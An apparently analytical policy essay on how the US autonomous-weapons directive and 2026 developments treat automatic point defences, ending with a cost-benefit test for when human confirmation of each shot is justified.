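The Department of Defense reissued the directive in January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (ASDNews, 2023), a reprint of the department's announcement, describes the core of the policy as unchanged. The new text kept the requirement for human judgment and the two-stage senior review, but paragraphs 1.2.d(2) and 1.2.d(3) widened the exemption for defence.

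Exempt defences may now engage only "materiel targets", whereas the earlier text excluded "selecting humans as targets". Both versions cover a defence that fires at crewed jets or boats, because these are materiel whether or not anyone is aboard. The F/A-18s that USS Gettysburg fired at would have counted as materiel targets. The condition stops a gun from picking out individuals, but it doesn't protect the crew of an aircraft that the software has mistaken for a missile.

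The 2023 text also covers "networked defense", in which the weapon is not located on the base or ship it protects. The 2012 wording exempted a destroyer's automatic mode when the destroyer defended itself, but not when it defended a nearby carrier, because that was not "onboard defense" of the carrier. Both are now exempt. The department still requires the defence to be "local", but it sets no maximum distance and the glossary does not define the word. The further a weapon is from what it defends, the more its identification problem resembles that of area defence.

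The largest extension is for uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An operator-supervised weapon may defend them against materiel targets without senior review, and the directive's paragraph on them omits both the word "local" and the requirement for a time-critical or saturation attack. The flow chart at the end of the directive's guidelines has the same difference, so it is probably deliberate. An uncrewed patrol boat's gun may therefore be exempt from senior review even if the target is a single slow drone that the operator has three minutes to look at. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of autonomous weapons, told Breaking Defense that this addition had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, provided its self-defence system fired at equipment, not people.

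The department dropped the rule about lost radio links from the 2023 text and instead denies the semi-autonomous exemption to any weapon that also has an autonomous mode. A developer therefore cannot avoid review by describing a weapon with both modes as semi-autonomous. But the change replaces a specific design rule with a question about what the developer intends the weapon to do.

The table applies the two texts to several uses. All of them assume that an operator can intervene.

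| Use | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun fires at missiles heading for that ship | Exempt | Exempt |
| A gun inside a base fires at incoming mortar rounds | Exempt | Exempt |
| A launcher some distance from a base defends it through a data network | Unclear | Exempt if the defence is "local" |
| A destroyer defends another crewed ship against a saturation attack | Senior review, on a strict reading | Exempt if the defence is "local" |
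| A gun on an uncrewed boat fires at one slow drone | Senior review | Exempt |
| A jammer disables attacking drones | Exempt | Exempt |
| A base's gun fires at people crossing the fence | Senior review | Senior review |

Neither text clearly covers the defence of a town, because a town is not an "installation" in the ordinary sense. US forces protecting a city with automatic guns like those in Kyiv, or with interceptors like Iron Dome's, would have a weaker claim to the exemption than a ship's captain has.

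### What exempt weapons must still satisfy

The exemption removes only the senior review. Two of the three reviewers are the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Under the rest of the 2023 text:

- designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapon;
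- testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts;
- the controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to turn its functions on and off;
- the service that acquires the weapon must ensure that lawyers review it;
- anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the ROE.

The last requirement preserves the duty to verify targets. A captain who switches an Aegis ship to Auto-Special must still take every feasible precaution, but must do most of the checking earlier, when approving the criteria.

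The department also requires every autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what the commander and operator intended. The 2012 text included only the time limit. If the weapon cannot stay within these limits, it must stop or get further input from the operator. For a gun that defends a base, this could mean a fixed arc of fire and a mode that switches itself off after half an hour.

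The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that if machine learning changes how a system operates, testers must check again that it has kept its safety features. Suppose engineers retrain a counter-drone gun's camera software on pictures of a new Russian drone. The gun may recognise that drone better but also start to mistake a friendly interceptor for it, so testing with the new drone alone would not be enough.

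An exempt weapon does not have to pass a review by senior officials outside the programme. In that review, the officials must check before development that the weapon's targeting logic and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Before fielding, they check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, and that someone will monitor changes in the places where forces use it. These checks are directly relevant to the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, when Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the war it was in. The ordinary acquisition process may include the same checks, but the directive does not guarantee that the same senior officials will see the results.

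Acquisition staff must record why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before development and again before fielding. Regional commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the terms of the exemption, for example by setting a base's counter-drone gun to fire automatically at people. The directive does not require anyone to publish the acquisition staff's records. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't check how strictly the department interprets "local" or "time-critical".

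In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review even for a weapon that is not exempt. The 2012 text expressly excluded the legal review from such waivers. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, though another part of the directive, which the clause does not mention, sets out a general duty to obtain a legal review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records an enacted section that covers notification of waivers under the directive and adds provisions on legal reviews.

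The ordinary process is under pressure to move faster. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson as saying in October that the national counter-drone task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". Vincent reports that the guidance on the "risk of inaction" that followed in November is aimed at the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Those approvals are the main check left on an exempt gun before it reaches a base.

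### No general duty to confirm each shot

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each target, because under the department's definition an operator-supervised weapon can select and engage targets "without further operator input after activation". A person may exercise judgment when designing the weapon, setting its criteria, switching it on or watching it work. How much judgment is appropriate at each stage depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive gives no scale for measuring it.

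Operators must select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, but they may select a group. Under the 2023 glossary, a "specific target group" must be a discrete group, such as one particular flight of enemy aircraft, and not a general class or type. An Aegis ship is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if an officer approves firing at the six missiles now on the screen. If the captain instead sets it in advance to fire at anything low, fast and heading for the ship, it is acting as an autonomous weapon, because nobody has selected those particular missiles.

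The definition of operator supervision is hard to apply to the fastest defences, because it requires that the operator be able to intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx operator can break off after one burst. A tank crew can switch Trophy off, but not in time to stop a single shot at a grenade. Supervision could mean a chance to stop each shot, in which case no system this fast could qualify for the exemption. It could also mean a chance to stop the system after a mistake. Trophy could then qualify, although the first mistake might already have killed someone. The second reading fits the purpose of the exemption better, since a person is least likely to be able to stop the first shot in a time-critical attack.

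The department also accepts some risk of error. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, not as avoiding all risk by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so a programme office could in principle accept one false engagement in a thousand for a gun on an empty range and one in a million for a gun beside an airport. The directive leaves that choice to the people who test and approve the weapon.

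Public statements can give a different impression. Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) have assured Americans that AI will not replace people as the final decision-makers. This may be how the forces plan strikes, but it is department policy, not a rule in the directive. For an automatic gun, the assurance is true only if switching the gun on counts as the final decision.

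### The update ordered in June 2026

President Donald Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the department 90 days to issue the update and requires it to review the new version every year. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

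NSPM-11 contains no rule for defensive weapons and does not mention human confirmation. The closest it comes is requiring AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An automatic gun that an operator watches and can stop would satisfy that definition. So the memorandum gives no reason to expect a stricter rule for point defence, though it does not order a looser one.

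The deadline was 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public sign that the department had issued the update. It could have done so without announcing it, but the 2023 edition remains the latest known text.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days would allow enough analysis. In a letter on the planned revision, he asked how the department would prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing friendly fire against American troops. He also warned that the United States could lose bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident, which would give an enemy a motive to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing one. Ordinary testing can miss this risk. With a point defence, the enemy might make a friendly aircraft look like an incoming drone. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker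 questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department still largely does not disclose how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

The memorandum followed a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. The department wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with unprecedented coercive measures against the company. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) links NSPM-11 to the dispute, and the memorandum instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. How the dispute affects missile defence depends on what "fully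 autonomous" means. If the term excludes weapons that an operator supervises and can stop, Anthropic's safeguards would not affect most point defences. But the directive counts those weapons as autonomous too, so a contract would have to state which meaning it used.

### The April 2026 change to targeting doctrine

The Pentagon also revised its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's website, quotes the new text as referring to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek concludes that this ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

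The official evidence is much more limited. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), covering May to July, confirms that the Air Force changed its targeting publication to include updates from JP 3-60, the joint manual. This supports the report that the joint manual changed, but not the quoted wording about AI. The Russian press summary mentioned earlier also treats AI-initiated actions as a matter for the future.

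Even if the quotation is exact, Wondrasek's conclusion is too strong. "Actions" could include moving a sensor or proposing a target as well as firing. By then, American policy had allowed supervised weapons to fire without approval of each shot for more than 13 years. The change would matter more for planned strikes, where people normally have time to approve targets, than for a ship's defence against missiles.

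### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the framework would require weapons to:

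- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- comply with international law, the ROE and department policy.

The committee repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and added that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. It also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The framework closely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft.

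The six requirements do not include human confirmation of each target. Aegis and Phalanx already have operators, overrides and manual modes, so they would probably need better records more than changes to how they fire. The committee would also write the existing review process into statute. If the statute includes the exemptions, point defences would keep their current treatment, and the department could no longer change it by reissuing a directive.

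The records could be used to calculate an error rate for air defences. The committee's proposed repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses would provide the number of mistakes. The target-selection records could provide the total number of engagements, if the department kept one for every engagement and let someone count them.

Enforcement would depend largely on the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which would check that weapons work as expected against an adaptive enemy. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Tests of a defence against a mixture of missiles, decoys, friendly drones and airliners would matter most for identification, and they are expensive.

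The House Armed Services Committee took a different approach in its June version. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that this version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". The directive would then cover software like Maven, which draws up target lists but does not fire anything. That would address the kind of failure seen at Minab, where the mistake was in a target record. It would make little difference to a gun that finds airborne targets by itself, because the directive already covers such weapons.

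Section 113 of the December 2026 House text concerns autonomous defence against small drones. The 2023 directive would already exempt such a defence system from senior review if an operator supervised it and it protected a base or a crewed ship against a time-critical or saturation attack. The Senate committee's framework will become law only if it stays in the version that both chambers pass and the president signs.

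### The Red Cross position

The ICRC focuses on the target and its surroundings, while the American exemption depends on what is under attack and how urgent the threat is. In 2021, the ICRC called on states to prohibit by treaty autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force to people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within limits. States might, for example, restrict them to targets that are military objectives by their nature and to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects. The ICRC also wants limits on the duration, area and scale of their use, and human supervision that allows timely intervention and deactivation.

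The position does not exempt defensive weapons as a class, but it would allow many of them. A ship's gun that fires at missiles over open sea for a few minutes, with an operator ready to override it, meets nearly every condition. So does a gun that fires at mortar rounds over an isolated base, since a mortar round is a military object by nature.

Drones are more difficult. A commercial quadcopter becomes a military objective when someone uses it to carry a grenade, but a rule that allows automatic fire only at objects that are military by nature might not cover it. A strict rule about the presence of civilians would also be a problem for Kyiv's turrets, because they fire above an inhabited city. The ICRC offers both restrictions as examples, so a treaty could replace them with others, such as a fixed arc of fire. But if applied strictly, the ICRC's two restrictions would forbid automatic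 fire in some of the places where Ukraine now relies on automated guns.

### The UN draft

Since 2017 a group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. It must now draft elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether the instrument will be binding, and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations.

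The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported on 27 September 2026, in *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ*, that the latest version of the draft no longer requires a person to check the target before a strike. UNN attributes the change to the United States and Russia in its headline, and warns that it could cause more mistaken attacks and civilian deaths.

The deleted requirement would have affected point defence more than almost any other use of force. Without an exception, a duty to check every target before firing would have outlawed Trophy's normal operation and the automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis. States that own such systems therefore had a reason, unrelated to attacks on people, to oppose the requirement. They could have asked for an exception only for incoming munitions. Deleting the requirement altogether also removes it from planned strikes on vehicles and buildings,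 where a person usually has time to check the target.

Even if the review conference accepted the September wording, states would still have to negotiate a protocol to create new law, and the protocol would bind only those that ratified it. Article 57's duty to take feasible precautions already applies, whether or not there is a separate rule on human checks.

### British, NATO and Chinese policy

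Britain accepts that a person need not approve or even watch each shot. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, quotes British policy as seeking "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Under the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, this involvement may be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's limits beforehand. The policy gives the example of hypersonic missiles attacking a Royal Navy ship, when the ship's defences might have to open fire faster than a person could react. For ships, Britain reaches much the same result as the United States, but through a general standard instead of a list of exemptions.

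NATO's principles, which it adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They have no special rule for defence, so a Phalanx crew could comply by choosing careful criteria and supervising the gun.

China defines the weapons it would ban so narrowly that the ban would cover few point defences. Its 2022 paper for the UN group called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout their task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and can learn to exceed human expectations. A weapon with a working off switch lacks the third feature, so the definition would allow a ship's automatic gun. It would also allow many offensive weapons that choose their own targets, as long as someone could stop them.

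### The Trump-Xi understanding

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said, on 20 November 2026, that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. He presented this as one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The agreement appears to go further than Xi's November 2024 understanding with President Joe Biden, which concerned human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

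Bessent's description leaves open when a human must be involved, and it makes no exception for defensive weapons. If a human must approve each shot, both countries would have to give up automatic modes their warships already have, and neither shows any sign of doing so. If it is enough for people to set the limits and be able to intervene, the understanding requires no more than the two governments' existing policies on point defence.

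## When omitting human confirmation is justified

American policy lets a supervised point defence fire without human confirmation, and British policy accepts the same for ships. Commanders must still judge when to use that freedom. Supporters of the exception usually give five reasons: delay can kill defenders, the targets are objects, the area is small, incoming weapons behave distinctively, and a person still chooses when to switch the system on. All five hold for a mortar round falling on an isolated base, but they are much weaker for a swarm of drones over a city.

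### The lives at stake on each side

In a saturation attack, missiles may reach the ship while an officer is still approving shots at the first few. Holding fire then also causes casualties, and on land these may include people with no part in the fighting, such as patients in a hospital beside the base.

Automatic fire shifts some of the defenders' danger onto other people. Airliner passengers, who could be shot down by mistake, gain nothing from a warship's survival and, unlike its sailors, have not accepted the risks of military service. Even fire at a correctly identified target can kill bystanders, because wreckage and the defenders' own shells can fall on them.

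The Pentagon might not count deaths from interception debris as a failure of the weapon. In 2012 it defined an "unintended engagement" as force resulting in damage to people or objects that operators did not intend as targets. In 2023 it changed "resulting in damage to" to "against". Human Rights Watch, in a review of the 2023 directive, warns that the new wording could leave out harm to anyone the weapon did not target. The full definition covers some of this harm, since it includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the ROE and the commander's intent allow. But if debris from a lawful, proportionate interception killed two people in the street, their deaths would probably fall outside it.

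### Objects with people inside them

A gun that shoots at rockets does not raise some of the hardest questions about autonomous weapons, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to direct their attacks only at lawful targets, binds the people who attack rather than their equipment. On this view, even a weapon with little ability to tell targets apart can be lawful where it will meet only lawful ones. Wood considers missile defences an easy case because their targets "can, by definition, only be hostile".

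That is true of missiles, but the software fires at tracks it has labelled as missiles, which in 2003 included a British Tornado. Wood adds that military aircraft fly far faster than airliners and carry IFF. Neither difference is reliable, because a fighter may cruise at an airliner's speed and IFF equipment can fail, as it did in the Tornado and Gettysburg cases. Wood concedes that some weapons designed to attack equipment can hit civilian objects, as when a missile that homes in on radar transmissions strikes a civilian radar. The commander must therefore know what else is in the area, and whether a weapon is lawful may depend on where it is used.

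Wood also considers a weapon that its user expects to make mistakes. In the example, an enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol, so it would also kill perhaps three to five civilians. Wood argues that the attacker is targeting the command centre either way, and that the law would require the drone because fewer civilians would die.

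This reasoning does not allow a captain to treat an airliner hit by an automatic gun as incidental loss in an attack on missiles. Wood's attacker has already established that the building is a military objective. The captain has approved only a description of a target, so it is still in doubt whether a particular track is a missile.

### A small area and distinctive behaviour

If harmless aircraft are spread evenly, the number that enter a defence's field of fire grows with the area it covers and the time it is switched on. A gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres covers about 7 square kilometres, while a missile launcher with a range of 20 kilometres covers about 1,260, almost 180 times as much.

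*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and attack any that matched its library of targets. The weapon passed its tests, but the Pentagon rejected it, partly because officials thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches. Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, contrasts it with CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that sat on the seabed and released a torpedo at hostile submarines. CAPTOR ignored surface ships, no civilians travelled at that depth, and friendly submarine crews knew where the mines were.

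Whether a weapon is defensive is a poor guide to how many harmless objects it will encounter. CAPTOR was hardly a point defence, but its surroundings made it safer. Patriot was purely defensive in 2003, yet coalition flights vastly outnumbered the missiles its crews had to engage.

The argument from distinctive behaviour has a similar limit, because a friendly jet can match criteria written for a missile. Enemies can also adapt by sending slower weapons if they learn that a gun ignores anything slower than 250 metres per second. The defenders must then lower that threshold and accept that more harmless aircraft will match the criteria. Criteria that worked at the start of a war therefore need retesting after every change.

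### The decision to switch the system on

Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, argues that a preoccupation with the last seconds before a strike hides most of the human judgement involved. People design the weapon, choose its mission and decide where and when to activate it. The monograph, published by the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, proposes four requirements for using autonomous weapons:

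- certification, so that the people who plan and operate them have specific training;
- authority, so that orders state which commanders may release them and under what conditions;
- restrictions on targets, places and times, adapted to each operation;
- accountability, with a duty to report and investigate unintended engagements.

Work similarly concludes that a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack can cover all the automatic steps that follow directly from it. Work would therefore let commanders decide whether anyone watches or approves those steps. If someone had to do so for every step, a bomb that releases 40 guided submunitions seconds before impact would need 40 operators.

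Another argument for deciding early is psychological. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, points out that people who program and activate a weapon usually have time to think, whereas an officer under attack relies on fast, intuitive judgement. Heller would replace control during combat with "meaningful human certification" beforehand, which means choosing a lawful target or class of targets and ensuring that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could.

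Heller's most relevant evidence is a 1993 experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from incoming aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They had information on radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies, and changes of speed and height. They ignored how common hostile aircraft were and how reliable each source was, and they recalled more of the evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees. The experiment suggests that an officer's approval may stop fewer mistakes than people assume, but Heller reports no comparison with an automatic system, so it doesn't show that a machine would have done better.

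Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that programming a system is not the same as deciding to kill in the moment, because the programmer cannot know exactly what the weapon will attack. Unlike a machine, a soldier who fires at an unseen enemy still understands what it means to take a life. They also accuse Heller of comparing flawed people with an idealised machine. Two of Heller's accuracy figures, both around 95%, came from companies' publicity, and one was for a product for spotting concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

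The moral part of this reply barely applies to a gun that fires at mortar rounds, since destroying a shell kills nobody unless something goes wrong. Schwarz and Renic accept that AI is useful for narrow tasks in closed environments, and a few minutes of missile defence over an empty sea is close to that. Their practical warning still applies to point defence, because Patriot's programmers worked far from any battle and their criteria were still too broad for Iraq.

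Militaries and other observers accept automatic defences partly because they believe an operator is meaningfully involved. Deveraux is also sceptical of this supervision, because automation bias and the speed of the engagement may leave the operator with little to contribute. Deveraux cites the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke, who compare such a team of human and machine to a minotaur, with the machine as the head and the person as the body. If they are right, the written limits and the decision to activate the system provide most of the protection, and an operator's presence at the console should not excuse careless limits.

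### How the exception can spread

Human Rights Watch, one of the strongest critics of autonomous weapons, says the directive's exception for local defence against materiel targets "may be legitimate". It objects more to the undefined standard of "appropriate" human judgment and to waivers that could let even a weapon that targets people skip senior review. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed that review. The department may have developed nothing controversial, or the exemptions may have been wide enough to cover what it had developed.

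The 2023 exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is particularly easy to apply too broadly. Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. For example, a robot dog carrying supplies might come near a formation of crewed tanks and open fire to defend itself.

Breaking Defense also suggests that the exemption for networked defence allows a weapon to keep firing after it loses contact with a remote operator. That reading is doubtful, because the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, and operators cannot supervise a weapon they can neither see nor stop. But the department removed an explicit rule about lost radio links from the same text, so commanders would be wise to specify in their own orders whether a weapon may keep firing after losing contact.

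Deveraux goes further and proposes a "drone bubble" in which many small drones hover around a unit and fly into enemy drones or aircraft. An operator with a tablet would normally watch them. If the unit came under attack or was in danger of being overrun, the commander could release the operator to join the fight, leaving the swarm unsupervised. The unit would probably also be calling for air support, so supervision would end just as friendly helicopters were on their way. Deveraux recognises that the drones may struggle to tell friend from foe, especially under electronic attack, and suggests planning around friendly aircraft. A safer rule would ground the swarm, or let it attack only small drones, whenever nobody was watching it.

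### A test for omitting confirmation

Whether confirmation is worth the delay depends on how many real threats it lets through and how many mistakes it prevents. Suppose that a defence can either fire by itself or wait for a person to approve each shot. The comparison needs four quantities:

- p, the share of tracks that are real threats;
- d, the extra share of those threats that get through because of confirmation, whether the person approves too late or wrongly refuses;
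- f, the chance that the system, left to itself, fires at a harmless track;
- c, the share of those errors that confirmation would stop.

C_m is again the harm of letting a threat through and C_f the harm of a false engagement. For each track, the expected harm that confirmation causes is p × d × C_m. The expected harm it prevents is (1 − p) × f × c × C_f, because only harmless tracks can lead to a false engagement. A force should omit confirmation only if:

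p × d × C_m > (1 − p) × f × c × C_f

The table applies the test to two cases, both with f = 0.1, c = 0.5, C_m = 100 and C_f = 200. All the numbers are illustrative.

| | Ship under attack | Mixed airspace |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tracks that are threats (p) | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Extra threats let through (d) | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Harm caused by confirmation, per track | 28.5 | 0.1 |
| Harm prevented by confirmation, per track | 0.5 | 9.5 |
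| Result | Omit it | Keep it |

Of every 1,000 tracks around the ship, 950 are threats. Requiring human confirmation lets 285 more of these through and prevents an average of only 2.5 false engagements. The harm of a false engagement would have to be 57 times greater to justify keeping confirmation on the ship. In the mixed airspace, confirmation lets one more threat through per 1,000 tracks but prevents 47 or 48 false engagements, so it is clearly justified there.

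The hardest case is fast missiles in crowded airspace. With p = 0.05 and d = 0.3, confirmation causes 1.5 units of harm and prevents 9.5, so the force should keep it even though people will die as a result. If threats are common but slow, with p = 0.95 and d = 0.02, confirmation causes 1.9 units and prevents 0.5, so firing automatically does less harm. But a crew facing slow threats probably has time to look, and the duty to take feasible precautions may then require them to do so regardless of the calculation.

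A commander should apply the test separately to each kind of track. Suppose that half the tracks resemble the ship case and half the mixed airspace. On average, confirmation causes 14.3 units of harm per track and prevents 5. Dropping it for every track would therefore save an average of 9.3 units per track, but dropping it only for the first group would save 14, and people would still check the second. Aegis crews can already do this by setting different modes for missiles and aircraft. It works only if the software can sort the tracks, since nobody would check a jet mislabelled as a missile.

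### The inputs that are hardest to know

The input d is the easiest to estimate, because a force can time its crews in exercises. If one officer can approve shots at only three of eight missiles, and an interceptor hits 80% of the time, shots at the other five would have stopped four on average. Requiring confirmation therefore lets through an extra 4/8 of the missiles, so d is 0.5. Estimates of p are less stable, since the mix of aircraft can change within minutes when aircraft return from a strike or an airport reopens.

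False engagements are rare, so measuring their rate, f, requires a great many trials with harmless aircraft, including some that are damaged or have broken IFF. Accuracy figures from a manufacturer's demonstration are a poor substitute for these trials. The weights given to the two harms are as open to dispute here as they were for the confidence threshold.

The hardest input to estimate is probably c, because it depends on what the person can see and how the system fails. If the operator sees only the system's false label, c may be close to zero. If a controller on another ship has the aircraft's flight plan, c may be close to one. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of people approving up to 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Those were planned strikes, and a crew during a raid would have even less time.

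The test creates a perverse incentive, because a force that trains its officers badly and gives them poor displays will measure a low c, which counts as a reason to remove them. The fair comparison is with confirmation as it would work after reasonable improvements, such as a second radar feed or a direct line to air traffic control. The comparison should also leave out errors that an operator watching the automatic mode would have stopped anyway.

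People can add errors as well. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a hostile aircraft, although their radar data was correct. If the officer can order shots that the software would not have taken, and does so against a share g of harmless tracks, the harm that confirmation prevents becomes (1 − p) × (f × c − g) × C_f. With f = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the benefit disappears once g reaches 0.05. Crews can avoid this by limiting the officer to a veto, but the officer then couldn't order a shot at a real missile that the software had missed.

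### A drone swarm near a civil airport

Suppose 38 attack drones approach an airport while two airliners are coming in to land. The share of real threats is 0.95, the same as for the ship under attack. But if each drone that gets through would kill one person on average and an airliner carries 200, then C_m is 1 and C_f is 200. With the other inputs unchanged, confirmation causes 0.285 units of harm per track and prevents 0.5. The commander should therefore keep confirmation, even though most tracks are hostile. If each drone could kill a hundred people in a crowded terminal, the numbers would match the ship's, and automatic fire would cause less harm.

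Identifying aircraft by motion alone would not protect airliners well, because they land at speeds not much faster than a propeller drone's. Size, position on the approach path and contact with the control tower are better evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, and the tower can supply the last two within seconds.

The best solution is to clear civil aircraft from the airspace before switching the guns to automatic. An airliner 10 kilometres from the runway lands in a little over two minutes, while a propeller drone detected at the same distance takes about three to arrive. With early detection, the tower could stop departures, divert distant flights and let the last aircraft land before the drones arrived. If the radar first detects the drones at 2 kilometres, the crew have only 36 seconds, and the airliners will still be in the air. Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control,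 which Work says matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. An airport's defences need the same ability to protect civil traffic.

### A gun that protects an uncrewed vehicle

The argument that omitting confirmation saves defenders' lives mostly disappears when nobody is on board. Suppose that half the objects approaching a supply robot are real threats. If losing the robot counts as 1 unit of harm and the other inputs are the same as in the ship example, confirmation causes 0.15 units of harm per track and prevents 5. Automatic fire would be justified only if losing the robot were at least a sixth as bad as a false engagement.

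Some uncrewed vehicles would meet that condition, such as one carrying wounded soldiers or a boat that is the only thing between a missile and a crewed ship. The people who depend on such a vehicle belong in C_m. The 2023 exemption does not distinguish these vehicles from other uncrewed vehicles.

A narrower exemption could cover only munitions already in flight towards the vehicle. The gun could then fire at an incoming guided missile without approval, but not at the truck or helicopter that launched it. This would answer much of Kallenborn's objection, because a robot that strayed near enemy tanks would have no automatic authority to attack them. The exemption would not cover a drone that was only watching the vehicle, but an operator would often have time to approve that shot.

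### A networked city defence

A city's defenders can link their radars, guns and missile launchers so that one unit can fire on another's track. A distant radar can also detect even a jet drone early enough for an operator to examine it. Suppose that 60% of tracks are threats and that earlier detection cuts d from 0.3 to 0.02. With the ship's values for the other inputs, the harm that confirmation causes falls from 18 units per track to 1.2. Confirmation still prevents 4 units of harm per track, so it is now justified where automatic fire would have been better without the network.

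Linking the guns also changes how errors spread. Suppose an aircraft crosses the zones of 20 independent guns, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing at it by mistake. The chance that at least one fires is about 2%. If all 20 rely on a shared track, the chance may fall to one in a thousand, but every gun in range could fire at the same aircraft. The defenders need the shared track for early warning and a separate sensor at each gun to check it.

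Falling wreckage makes a city harder to defend than a ship. If D is the expected harm from shooting a drone down, a successful interception reduces expected harm by only C_m − D. A surveillance drone passing overhead may do less damage than its wreckage would in a crowded street. Software can allow for this, much as Iron Dome lets some rockets fall on open ground, but people have to set the values for each district beforehand.

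A defensible plan might allow automatic fire at fast objects close to a power station, in closed airspace and for the length of one raid. Operators would approve shots at slower objects that the network had detected early. If a gun lost contact with its operator, it would stop firing unless someone on site could take over. That would let some drones through, but a gun that kept firing could hit the city's own interceptor drones, because it might no longer be receiving their positions.

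### Conditions that most positions share, and those in dispute

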